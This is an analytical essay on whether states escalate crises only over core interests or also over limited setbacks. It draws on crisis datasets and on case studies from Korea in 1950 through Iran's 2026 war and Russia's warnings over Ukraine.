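| Limited military damage | Sweden over the Åland Islands, 1921 | Limited setback | Low |
| Political, including overthrow of the regime | Nicaragua and others facing Cuban-backed invasions by exiles, 1959 | Regime survival | Low |
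| Territorial | China in Manchuria, 1931–32 | Core interest, if it is home territory | Low |
| Influence | The United States in Panama, 1989–90 | Limited setback | Low |
| Grave damage, such as mass bombing | Taiwan, 1958 | Usually a core interest | High |
| Existence | Ethiopia facing Italy, 1934–36 | Core interest | High |

The low-stakes group includes governments facing overthrow and countries facing the loss of a province, so a state that responds violently to a "low-stakes" threat is not necessarily responding to a limited setback.

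### When states mirror each other

Beardsley and colleagues examined all 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They divided the start of each into three steps: the act that triggered the crisis, the response of the state it threatened, and the first state's counter-response. They coded each step as violent or non-violent. They jointly estimated the chances of a violent response and a violent counter-response, so that unmeasured features of a crisis that raised both chances would not distort the results. They also controlled for each side's military spending and level of democracy.

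They expected restraint to be most effective when it came from a state that obviously had a lot at stake, because its rival would not mistake the restraint for weakness and so would be restrained in turn. Instead, they found that states were more likely to respond in kind to both violence and restraint when their opponent had little at stake.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that when a challenger has little at stake, its target uses force after 70 per cent of violent triggers and 20 per cent of non-violent ones. When the challenger fears for its existence, the figures might be 55 and 35 per cent. The target is then less likely to use force after a violent trigger but more likely to use it after a non-violent one. Beardsley and colleagues published their actual results as graphs and offer the full estimates on request, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

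They suggest that states retaliate more freely when the stakes are low because they do not expect the fighting to spread. In 36 of the crises, the states perceived only a low threat but used violence at all three steps. Recent examples include border fighting between Turkey and Syria in 2012, between India and Pakistan in 2014, and between Afghanistan and Pakistan at the Torkham crossing in 2016. Many of the 36 were territorial disputes in which neither side expected the violence to reach its capital.

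These crises give some support to the view that limited setbacks provoke escalation, since governments do use force when their country's existence is not at risk. But an army that returns fire across a border is not necessarily escalating, since both sides may expect this. The study cannot distinguish escalation from expected retaliation because it counts both an exchange of shots and an invasion as violence. It is therefore better evidence on whether states retaliate than on how harshly they do so. Beardsley and colleagues also do not give the total number of low-threat crises, so the figure of 36 cannot be converted to a rate.

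States' reluctance to hit back at an opponent with high stakes fits the balance of interests, in which the side that cares less gives way. But this does not explain why states are also less likely to respond with restraint when such an opponent shows restraint. The study by Beardsley and colleagues does not directly test whether states fight only for core interests, because it compares each state's response with the opponent's stakes rather than the state's own.

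People who think a state's decision depends on what a loss leads to usually ask what will happen if the state yields. Beardsley and colleagues explain the result by what a state expects to happen if it fights. A government with little at stake may return fire over a border post because it thinks a wider war very unlikely, while one with a critical risk of 50 per cent may hold its fire because it thinks the chance of war is 60 per cent. Higher stakes can therefore go with less violence even if every state cares more about larger losses.

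Beardsley and colleagues rightly call the finding "speculative". They tested 18 hypotheses, confirmed five, and devised their explanation for the stakes result after seeing that the result contradicted two of the other hypotheses. Researchers who test so many relationships will sometimes find one that is due to chance. Two of the confirmed hypotheses concern the challenger's strength. States were more likely to respond peacefully to a non-violent challenge if the challenger spent heavily on its armed forces or had many allies. One exception was Turkey, which shot down a Russian aircraft that had briefly entered its airspace in November 2015, although Russia was far stronger.

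### Mixed regimes and proxies

Murauskaite's *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation* (2024) uses 360 ICB cases from 1963 to 2015, each covering one state's experience of a crisis. Two of her results are relevant here, although she did not examine the stakes directly.

The first concerns governments that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, which were the most likely to escalate when attacked. The pattern was weak and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Murauskaite attributes it to unstable institutions and low trust. It also fits Goemans's argument about the leaders of mixed regimes, which may therefore apply to the opening moves of a crisis as well as to the end of a war.

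Democracies escalated more often when the attacker was an autocracy (39 of 85 cases) than when it was another democracy (3 of 16). Sixteen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the difference is real, the attacker's identity affects how a government interprets an attack, perhaps because it expects an autocracy to do something worse next.

Murauskaite also looked at proxies, usually armed groups that a state sponsors against its rival. Proxies began 81 crises, 71 of them with violence. States were more likely to respond violently to a challenge from a proxy than to one from another state, even when the proxy's first move was peaceful. An armed group may well be fighting for its own survival, but few can destroy the state they fight, so the defender's stakes don't easily explain these responses. A more likely reason is that attacking a militia is much safer than attacking its sponsor.

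### The disputes that are missing from the data

All these studies start with crises that have already begun. By then, as Fearon pointed out, each state has taken its rival's visible strengths and interests into account. For example, a government does not usually threaten a rival's capital if it knows the rival will fight for it.

Suppose that states consider 200 challenges, 100 to a rival's core interests and 100 to minor ones. The rivals would fight over 90 of the core challenges and 20 of the minor ones. The challengers go ahead with all the minor challenges but only 15 of the core ones, choosing rivals that look weak, and six of those 15 rivals fight. A researcher who studied the resulting crises would find that states fought in 40 per cent of cases over core interests and 20 per cent of cases over minor ones, even though they would have fought over 90 per cent of the core challenges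 originally considered. Wars over minor interests would also outnumber wars over core interests by 20 to six.

The data also leave out many minor disputes. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James 2019) lists 86 "near crises" between 1918 and 2015, in which leaders perceived a threat and limited time to respond but did not see a heightened risk of fighting. The true number is probably higher, because events that die down quickly attract little press coverage. Violence triggered 22 per cent of the 86, compared with 46 per cent of 470 full crises.

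Their list includes the 2001 collision over the South China Sea and the 1988 incident in which an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. China and Iran both suffered public losses and did not retaliate with force. A study limited to full crises would miss both cases and so exaggerate how often states fight over limited setbacks. This is partly circular, because a government that decides early not to use force has less reason to expect fighting, so its restraint helps keep the case out of the crisis data.

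Iakhnis and James also found that a factor can matter at one stage of a dispute and not at another. The Middle East accounted for about the same share of near crises as of full crises. But they estimated that, with other conditions held at typical values, a crisis had an 8.1 per cent chance of becoming a full-scale war in the Middle East and a 3.9 per cent chance elsewhere. They present these models as illustrations. Stakes could work similarly, with a strong effect on which challenges states make and a weaker one on what happens afterwards.

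A separate problem with the measure of gravity is that coders judge the stakes partly by the violence a state faces or expects. Brecher and Wilkenfeld define a threat of grave damage partly as a threat of large casualties in war or of mass bombing, and their example of a threat to existence is the one Ethiopia faced from Italy's invasion. If researchers found that graver threats brought more violence, some of that relationship would come from the definitions. Leaders' memoirs add to the problem, because a leader who chose war has good reason to recall that the country's existence was in danger.

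Researchers can reduce the first problem by recording each move in order. *Introducing ICBe* describes a dataset that does this for the ICB crises, using the project's written histories. The dataset cannot add disputes that never became crises. Individual cases can help here, since historians can often establish what leaders thought was at stake before they chose a response. Three earlier cases provide five decisions to compare.

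| Decision | What was at stake | Signal beforehand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, October 1950 | North Korea's survival and a hostile army on the border | China had warned the United States through India | Large-scale intervention |
| United States, 22 October 1962 | Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba | President Kennedy had warned publicly against them | Naval blockade |
| United States, 27 October 1962 | An aircraft and its pilot | Officials had planned to retaliate | No retaliation |
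| Iraq, February 1991 | Kuwait and much of the army | Saddam Hussein had promised a great battle | Retreat and ceasefire |
| Iraq, January–February 1991 | The same, while the regime survived | The United States had warned against using chemical weapons | No chemical attack on coalition forces |

### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and soon overran most of it. In September, American-led United Nations forces landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon and recovered the South Korean capital. On 27 September, Washington authorised General Douglas MacArthur to continue north past the 38th parallel, where his forces could have stopped, and destroy the North Korean army.

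China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so in the early hours of 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Zhou told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did. The message reached Washington quickly. The US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought it was a bluff, and American officials considered Panikkar too sympathetic to Beijing to be a reliable messenger.

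Zhou named both the act and the response in this warning, although the RAND team describe China's signals as too subtle. The warning was weak because he risked almost nothing by giving it in private and through a third country. It also came after Washington had decided to advance. American troops began to cross the parallel on 7 October. Mao Zedong ordered Chinese forces into Korea the next day, and they crossed the Yalu River on 19 October.

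Historians disagree about when and why Mao decided to intervene in Korea. Allen Whiting, in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), described a reluctant government that acted out of fear for its security. Chen Jian, who had access to many more Chinese sources, argued in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao was inclined to intervene by August, before the Inchon landing. In Chen's account, Mao wanted to drive the Americans out of Korea and use the war to mobilise Chinese society behind the revolution. China began assembling an army near the border in July, though a cautious government might have done that too.

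The documents do not settle the question. In 1987 Chinese editors published a telegram from Mao to Stalin, dated 2 October, announcing that China would send troops. The Russian archives hold a different message from the same time, in which Mao said that China had better wait. Many historians now believe that Mao drafted the first telegram but did not send it, because several of his colleagues opposed the war. After issuing the order of 8 October, he hesitated again when he learned that Soviet aircraft would not immediately protect Chinese troops. He confirmed his decision on 13 October.

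Whether the 38th parallel was a real threshold depends partly on when Mao decided on war. If he had decided by August, an American halt at the parallel might only have delayed the fighting. If he was still undecided in early October, a halt might have kept China out, as Christensen believes. Mao's hesitations make it hard to believe he had decided by August, but they fit a weaker version of Chen's argument, in which Mao favoured war throughout the autumn and the American advance helped him win over his colleagues.

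In a telegram on 13 October, Mao told Zhou that if China stayed out, an enemy army on the Yalu would tie down Chinese forces in the north-east and control southern Manchuria's electricity supply, which came from dams on the river. He thought it would also encourage "reactionaries" at home and abroad. The Communists had been in power for only a year and were still fighting armed opponents in parts of the country.

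China had lost nothing of its own when Mao wrote this. He was worried about the effects of North Korea's defeat, as people who stress the consequences of a loss would expect. But those effects would have been on China's territory and its new regime, so the case fits almost as well with the view that states escalate over core interests. The two views differ only when a loss seems likely to lead to other losses that are not vital.

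### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. In September Kennedy warned that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviets placed offensive weapons there. American aircraft photographed the missile sites in October. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

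The missiles may not have threatened a core interest. They could reach much of the United States and would have increased the number of Soviet warheads able to do so, but the Soviet Union already had some long-range missiles and bombers and was building more. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that the missiles in Cuba did not greatly change the military balance, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy remarked that he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care. But he now expected that doing nothing would hurt him politically, and he feared that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would next try to force the Western powers out of Berlin.

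Reputation, domestic politics and fear of what would follow therefore all contributed to the blockade. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that only threats to survival lead states to accept a serious risk of war. Defenders of that view can reply that nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida threatened U.S. survival by any normal standard, whatever McNamara thought of the numbers. Kennedy's recordings of the meetings only partly support that reply.

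On 27 October, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, Kennedy's advisers had in effect set up a tripwire by provisionally agreeing that if a U-2 was shot down, the air force would destroy the anti-aircraft site responsible. Several of them now wanted to carry out the plan, but Kennedy held back.

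Kennedy had strong reasons not to retaliate. A strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have set off a series of reprisals just as a settlement seemed possible. It was also unclear who had ordered the attack. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow, so retaliation would have punished Khrushchev for a decision he had not made. Khrushchev was alarmed when he found out.

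That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and said privately that American missiles would leave Turkey within months. He also warned that the United States would shoot back if Cuba's defences fired on its aircraft again. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles.

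The two American decisions compare unusually well because the same president faced the same rival within a week. Kennedy risked war over missiles that had harmed nobody, but did not retaliate for an attack that had killed an American. The missiles would have stayed and might have led to further Soviet demands, while the loss of the aircraft was over as soon as it happened. This favours the view that states respond to what a loss leads to. Kennedy also seems to have become more anxious for a settlement after Anderson's death, whereas anger and humiliation should have made him more willing to strike if they had been decisive.

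However, Kennedy's restraint had lasted only a day when the crisis ended. He was ready to attack the anti-aircraft sites if the firing continued, so he had postponed retaliation more than ruled it out. A second U-2 would have been no more valuable than the first, but losing it would have suggested that the attacks would continue.

Khrushchev also accepted a setback, which was very public because the American promise about Turkey remained secret. Neither the Soviet state nor Castro's government fell. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, and his conduct over Cuba was among their complaints. A leader can evidently choose a limited setback over war and still suffer for it personally, though Khrushchev had many other critics by then.

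### Iraq, 1991

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces in January 1991 and launched a ground offensive on 24 February. Saddam had promised the "mother of all battles", but he ordered his army out of Kuwait within two days. The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February, when its troops held part of southern Iraq but had not advanced on Baghdad. Saddam then accepted a ceasefire that required him to give up his chemical and biological weapons and his longer-range missiles.

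Iraq had used chemical weapons extensively against Iran in the 1980s and had large stocks of them, but it did not use them against the coalition, even as its army collapsed. If states escalate only over core interests and regime survival, this restraint is simple to explain. Losing Kuwait was a severe but limited setback, and the coalition left Saddam in power. Using chemical weapons would have given the coalition a reason to remove him.

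On 9 January, the US secretary of state, James Baker, told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would seek to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait. Baker deliberately left open the possibility of a nuclear response, which President Bush had privately ruled out. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, said after defecting in 1995 that Iraq had feared nuclear retaliation.

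A threat of nuclear retaliation and a threat to the regime are different explanations, but they are hard to tell apart because a nuclear attack would also have endangered Saddam's rule. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that commanders had authority to fire missiles with chemical or biological warheads if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. If so, Iraq was reserving these weapons for something much graver than the loss of Kuwait.

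A more mundane explanation is that Iraq could not have used its chemical weapons effectively. Coalition bombing had disrupted its communications and transport, the ground attack moved too fast for its artillery, and coalition troops carried protective equipment. After the war, investigators found little sign that Iraq had moved chemical shells into Kuwait. This finding weakens the case for deterrence on the battlefield, though it may only mean that Saddam had decided beforehand to keep the shells back. Battlefield difficulties do not explain why Iraq used conventional warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. It had chemical warheads for those missiles and could aim at cities without knowing where coalition troops were.

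The American warnings did not deter everything they covered. Bush's letter to Saddam, which Aziz refused to accept, also threatened terrible consequences if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and the coalition did not remove Saddam for it. He may have judged correctly that Washington cared far more about chemical weapons. Or he may have largely ignored the letter and had other reasons for not using chemical weapons.

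The March uprising is the best evidence that the regime's survival mattered. Shia rebels took control of several southern cities, and Saddam came closer to losing power than at any time during the war with the coalition. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraqi helicopters had dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin near the rebel city of Karbala. The regime thus used chemical weapons within weeks of declining to use them against the coalition. But the rebels could not retaliate, so the use of sarin is also consistent with the argument that fear of American retaliation had restrained Saddam earlier.

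In both Korea and Kuwait, an American-led force expelled an invader and restored the border. Truman's government then sent its army on to destroy the North Korean state and the war widened, whereas Bush stopped and the war ended. The comparison supports the view that a beaten opponent will accept a limited loss if its regime can survive. But China also had hundreds of thousands of soldiers ready to intervene for North Korea, while Iraq had no ally willing to fight for it. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have used chemical weapons against an army advancing on Baghdad in 1991. The American-led advance on Baghdad in 2003 doesn't settle the question, because by then he no longer had a usable stockpile.

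## Iran, Russia, India and Pakistan: recent tests

Iran's crises since 2020 come closer than most to differing only in what was at stake. Between January 2020 and June 2025 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, faced a series of attacks that left his government in place. He answered with limited strikes, some announced beforehand. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war that killed him, and President Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. This time Iran attacked most of its neighbours and closed one of the world's main oil routes.

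### Iran's responses from 2020 to 2025

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, who directed Iran's operations abroad, near Baghdad airport. Five days later Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Iraq's prime minister said he had received a verbal message just before the attack, but that it did not specify the exact targets. The missiles killed nobody, though more than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries. An Iranian diplomat said that Iran had deliberately avoided harming Americans. US officials dismissed that idea, according to CBS News' *Iran says U.S. bears blame for Iranian forces shooting down plane*, and one said that American forces had several hours' warning, which could also explain why nobody died. Iran did not attack again, but hours after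 the strike its air defences mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an American missile and killed all 176 people on board.

In April 2024 an Israeli air strike on Iran's consulate compound in Damascus killed two Iranian generals. On the night of 13 April, Iran attacked Israel from its own territory for the first time, with about 300 drones and missiles. Officials in Iraq, Jordan and Turkey said Iran had warned them in advance, though American officials denied it. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of the drones and missiles, and the only person seriously injured was a seven-year-old girl. Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan, which Iranian officials played down.

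Iran attacked again on 1 October 2024, after Israel had killed the political leader of Hamas in Tehran and the leader of Hezbollah in Beirut. It gave much less warning and fired about 180 ballistic missiles, which killed one man in the West Bank. On 26 October Israel bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories, killing at least four soldiers. Iran threatened to respond but did not.

The Israeli attack of 13 June 2025 was much more serious. On the first day Israel killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and its Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime. Over 12 days Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran gave advance warning and then fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar.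 Nobody was hurt, and Trump announced a ceasefire within hours.

The American bombing hit Iran's home territory and a nuclear programme that its leaders called non-negotiable, so by most definitions it damaged a core interest. Iran's reply was still close to symbolic, which suggests that a threat to a core interest was not enough to make Iran escalate against the United States, at least when the attack was over in a night.

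### The war of 2026

Iran was weak at the start of 2026. War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026) describes nationwide protests that security forces put down in early January, probably killing thousands. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Israel killed Khamenei and several other senior officials on the first day.

Iran immediately struck all six Arab monarchies of the Gulf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026), but *Iran's War Strategy*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts five in the first 24 hours. Iran aimed at American bases but also hit hotels, apartment buildings and the airports at Dubai and Doha. A day later it attacked energy plants in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and later data centres. By 5 March the war had drawn in 14 countries. On 1 March a drone killed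 six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. US forces had not faced such an intense and sustained air attack since the Second World War, according to an army investigation obtained by CBS News and reported in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

Iran also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and stopped most traffic there. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) reports that Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel on 27 February to $118 on 31 March. It puts the number of Iranians killed by 7 April at 3,636, including 1,701 civilians.

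| Attack on Iran | What it threatened | Warning before Iran's reply | Iran's targets | Deaths from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of Soleimani, January 2020 | A commander and Iran's prestige | Message to Iraq | Two bases in Iraq | None |
| Damascus strike, April 2024 | Officers abroad | Notice to neighbours | Israel | None |
| Killing of allied leaders, July–September 2024 | Allies and influence | Little | Israel | 1 |
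| Israeli attack, June 2025 | Home territory and military leaders | Little | Israel | About 30 |
| American bombing, June 2025 | Nuclear programme | Clear advance warning | One base in Qatar | None |
| US-Israeli war, February 2026 | The regime's survival | General threat of a regional war | Israel, US bases, Gulf states and shipping | 20 civilians in Israel by 7 April; about 28 people in the Gulf by 20 May, besides Americans |

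Iran had given a strategic warning rather than a tactical one. On 1 February Khamenei told the Americans that if they started a war, "it will be a regional war". Washington may not have believed him. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai 2026) suggests that Trump may have expected the same muted response as after Soleimani's death. If so, Iran's restraint over limited setbacks misled the United States about how Iran would respond when its rulers were in danger.

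The Gulf states' behaviour counts against the view that an attack on home territory reliably brings escalation. Iran had fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at them by 17 May. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates struck Iran, but Qatar and Oman promoted talks, and none of the six launched an open war. Their air defences stopped most of the attacks, and Iran could have done much more damage to their oil, gas and desalination plants.

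### Did the threat to the regime make the difference?

The simplest explanation for the change is that Iran's rulers were fighting to survive. The Congressional Research Service thinks they probably saw the war as existential, and CSIS cites the danger of regime change as well as a wish to deter future attacks. The comparison with June 2025 is fairly strong because only eight months had passed and Khamenei had overseen both the earlier restraint and the preparations for a regional war, but other things had changed too.

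Iran's leaders may have learned that restraint did not protect them. Safaei (2026) argued shortly before the war that Tehran had come to prefer one decisive war, however painful, to repeated attacks that each left it weaker. This is better evidence than most because Safaei could not have known how Iran would respond. Heiran-Nia's *‘Unconditional Escalation’ Marks Iran’s Shifting Deterrence Strategy* similarly attributes the closure of Hormuz to a belief in Tehran that symbolic responses only invited more pressure and strikes.

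A state may escalate over a small loss if it expects the loss to lead to others. Suppose that each round of bombing does Iran 20 units of harm, and that a regional war would do 70 but end the attacks. Iran does better to absorb the bombing if it expects no more than three rounds, but to go to war at the first round if it expects four or more. The same bombing could therefore bring a token reply one year and a regional war the next, even if the regime was no closer to falling.

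The loss of allied forces explains the timing less convincingly. Iran had long relied on Hezbollah and other armed groups to deter attacks, and *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* (Juneau, 2026) argues that their failure has shifted Iran's attention to the Gulf. But Israel had crippled Hezbollah by the end of 2024, and the allied government in Syria fell that December. If these losses had been decisive, Iran should have responded more fiercely to the American bombing six months later. The losses better explain why Iran relied on its own missiles and on the strait in 2026 than why it escalated.

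The change of supreme leader also came too late to explain Iran's first attacks. Al Lawati, in *Iran's new leaders are taking risks their predecessors avoided*, contrasts the present leadership with the more cautious Ali Khamenei. But his son Mojtaba did not succeed him until 8 March, when Iran had already attacked across the region. Israel had killed many of Iran's senior commanders in June 2025, however, so their replacements could have made the armed forces bolder before Khamenei died. The new leadership better explains what Iran did after the spring.

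Iran may never have been as tolerant as it looked. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran showed restraint in 2024 and 2025 to keep options in reserve while it studied American and Israeli missile defences. It infers this largely from how well Iran fought later, which is weak evidence of what Iranian leaders intended at the time. The Topchubashov Center's *Restraint without withdrawal*, written while Ali Larijani still ran Iran's security council, describes a government that had accepted its regional losses and was quietly rebuilding. Even if Iran was deliberately holding back, the survival view predicts that a state will save its most damaging weapons for a threat to its survival.

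Iran was also harder to deter by February 2026. In June 2025 a heavy Iranian attack on American forces could have provoked a war to overthrow the regime. Eight months later that war had begun, so Iran had much less to lose by hitting back. In 1991, by contrast, Saddam Hussein could still hope that not using chemical weapons would keep him in power.

### From the June memorandum to the blockade

The fighting since the spring helps to distinguish the survival explanation from the learning explanation. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the regime had overcome the existential threat for the time being by September. Iran should then have become cautious again if only survival mattered, but should have kept answering smaller challenges with force if it had learned that restraint failed.

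Iran continued to use force. For weeks it tolerated Israeli attacks on Hezbollah in southern Lebanon, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Iran Risked an Attack on Israel*. After Israel bombed Dahiyeh, a suburb of Beirut, Iran fired missiles at Israel on 7 June, although Israel had not attacked Iran. Al Majalla's *Iran's new security doctrine and its old dilemma* (2026) reports that many in Tehran had concluded that "restraint was punished and pressure worked". Iran had also fired on Israel in October 2024 over the deaths of allies, so the June attack was not a complete break with the past.

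On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The United States agreed to lift the naval blockade imposed on Iranian ports in April and to allow Iran to sell oil. Iran agreed to use its best efforts to let commercial ships through Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days, while the two sides negotiated a final settlement. The memorandum provided for talks between Iran and Oman on the future administration of the strait. Iran took this to mean that it could control the traffic, but the United States did not accept that interpretation.

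Tankers then began to use a southern route close to Oman, and Iran attacked them. The United States bombed Iran on 26 June and much more heavily on 7 July, and the next day Trump declared the memorandum over. The blockade resumed on 14 July. Three days later an Iranian strike killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Iran reportedly rejected an American ceasefire proposal on 23 July, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026). During a pause in the fighting on 28 July, Iran launched a surprise attack on American forces in Jordan. The institute's *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to wear down American willingness to continue, not as retaliation.

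Iran thus gave up an agreement that had ended the blockade and reopened its oil trade, in a dispute over which side of a strait ships could use. That is hard to explain as a response to an immediate threat to the regime. Takeyh (2026), in *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over*, judges that control of the strait had become more important to Tehran than its nuclear programme. Iranian hardliners wanted that control as insurance against another attack. Chatham House's *Iran's calculus* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who said that Iran had sought to establish "a new level of deterrence" by firing for two more days after the Americans stopped in July. Rezaei later became head of the security council.

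Not all of Iran's leaders drew this lesson. The security council had approved the memorandum by 12 votes to one, with senior officers in favour. While it was in force, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that signing ten days earlier could have saved the lives of senior officials and spared important infrastructure.

The survival view still fits the level of violence better than it fits Iran's readiness to use force. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by late November neither side had returned to the intensity of the war's first weeks. On this evidence, Iran set no obvious limits in March because its regime was threatened, and it kept fighting when less was at stake because it expected further attacks.

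The blockade may provide a harder test. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that Iranian consumer prices rose by 85.8 per cent in the year to late November, and that officials are threatening to break the blockade by force. Like Japan after the oil embargo of 1941, Iran has reason to act before it grows weaker. But Trita Parsi, an analyst at the Quincy Institute, sees no consensus in Tehran on whether to do so, because some officials think the country can endure the sanctions and that a wider war could cause them to lose control at home. Parsi expects Iranian officials to wait until the new Democratic majority in Congress takes office in January and decides whether to keep funding the war.

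On 4 December Rezaei repeated that Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. Iran has not published the full list, but officials' statements indicate that it includes guarantees against new attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026). The same day, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran said that three tankers had hit mines in the strait, and Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense".

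American conduct does not fit the survival view well. CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* calls the war existential for the Iranian regime but something most Americans would like to forget. On that view, the side with less at stake should give way. The United States has dropped regime change as an immediate aim, but it had lost 18 service members by mid-September and was still enforcing the blockade in December. It also started the war, partly to prevent Iran from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon, even though Iran could not threaten American survival.

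### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

The puzzle with Russia is why it has not escalated. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, it has repeatedly warned of grave consequences if Western governments or Ukraine took certain steps. They took most of them, but Russia neither used nuclear weapons nor openly attacked a NATO country in return.

| Step | Russian warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American HIMARS rocket launchers reach Ukraine, June 2022 | President Putin said that Russia would hit new targets if Ukraine received longer-range missiles | Continued attacks within Ukraine |
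| Ukraine routs Russian forces in Kharkiv province, September 2022 | Earlier general warnings against outside interference | Mobilisation of 300,000 reservists and annexation of four provinces |
| Explosion damages the bridge to Crimea, 8 October 2022 | Former president Dmitry Medvedev had threatened a devastating response to attacks on Crimea | Mass missile attacks on Ukrainian cities and the power grid |
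| Ukraine retakes the city of Kherson, November 2022 | Putin had promised to defend Russian territory by all available means | Russian withdrawal across the Dnipro River |
| F-16 fighters arrive, summer 2024 | The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had called them a nuclear threat | No distinct response |
| Ukraine invades Kursk province, August 2024 | Standing threats over attacks on Russian soil | A conventional counter-attack, with North Korean troops |
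| American and British missiles strike inside Russia, November 2024 | Putin had said this would put NATO countries at war with Russia | A new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, fired at Dnipro |
| Ukrainian drones hit bomber bases, 1 June 2025 | Russia's nuclear doctrine covers attacks on its nuclear forces | Large drone and missile attacks on Ukrainian cities |

Kherson is the clearest case of a warning that Russia did not carry out. Putin annexed the province on 30 September 2022, days after saying that his promise to defend Russian territory was not a bluff. Six weeks later his army left the provincial capital. Moscow had called the city part of the homeland but treated it as a gain it could give up.

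In an essay on the website Almendron, Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British ambassador to Belarus, concludes from this that Russia has no red lines, only a changing set of options whose risks and benefits it compares at any given time. Escalation would be dangerous for Russia too, so the West can deter it by making those dangers clear. If the West tries to respect every limit Moscow declares, Moscow has a reason to declare more. Gould-Davies makes one exception for the survival of the regime, which he thinks is the only thing Putin seems to value more than a subordinate Ukraine. He recommends assuring Russia's elite that they could safely withdraw.

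Others believe the warnings referred to a real threshold and that Western governments carefully stayed below it. The United States first supplied rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres, withheld missiles with a range of 300 kilometres until 2024, and then waited months before allowing Ukraine to fire them deep into Russia. Each step was small enough for Moscow to get used to before the next. On this reading, the West was using salami tactics, and the same weapons might have provoked a much stronger response if they had all arrived in the first month of the war.

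Ukraine's boldest operations came without warning, so they do not fit this account of gradual steps. Ukraine invaded Kursk and claimed to have taken more than 1,000 square kilometres, the first foreign occupation of Russian territory since the Second World War. Russia did not announce that it had recovered the province until April 2025. In the attack on the bomber bases, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and damaged or destroyed at least ten aircraft, including some that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia had good reason to regard both operations as attacks on its core interests, but it responded with conventional weapons.

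But neither operation put the regime in danger, and Ukrainian rather than NATO forces carried them out. A defender of the threshold reading can still argue that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO entered the war or the Russian army collapsed. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said he had seen a genuine risk of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. The United States privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and China publicly opposed nuclear threats. Russia may therefore have held back because it feared the consequences, even though it cared a great deal about what it was losing.

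Nearly all the disagreement between the two readings concerns events that have not happened, and Western governments cannot safely test which reading is right. Later events do not settle the question either. In October 2025 Putin threatened a very strong response if the United States supplied Tomahawk cruise missiles, but Trump declined to supply them, so the threat was not tested. In January 2026 Russia fired an Oreshnik at western Ukraine and described the strike as retaliation for a drone attack on one of Putin's residences, which Ukraine denied making. Russia thus answered even an alleged attack on its leader's home with a conventional missile of a type it had used before.

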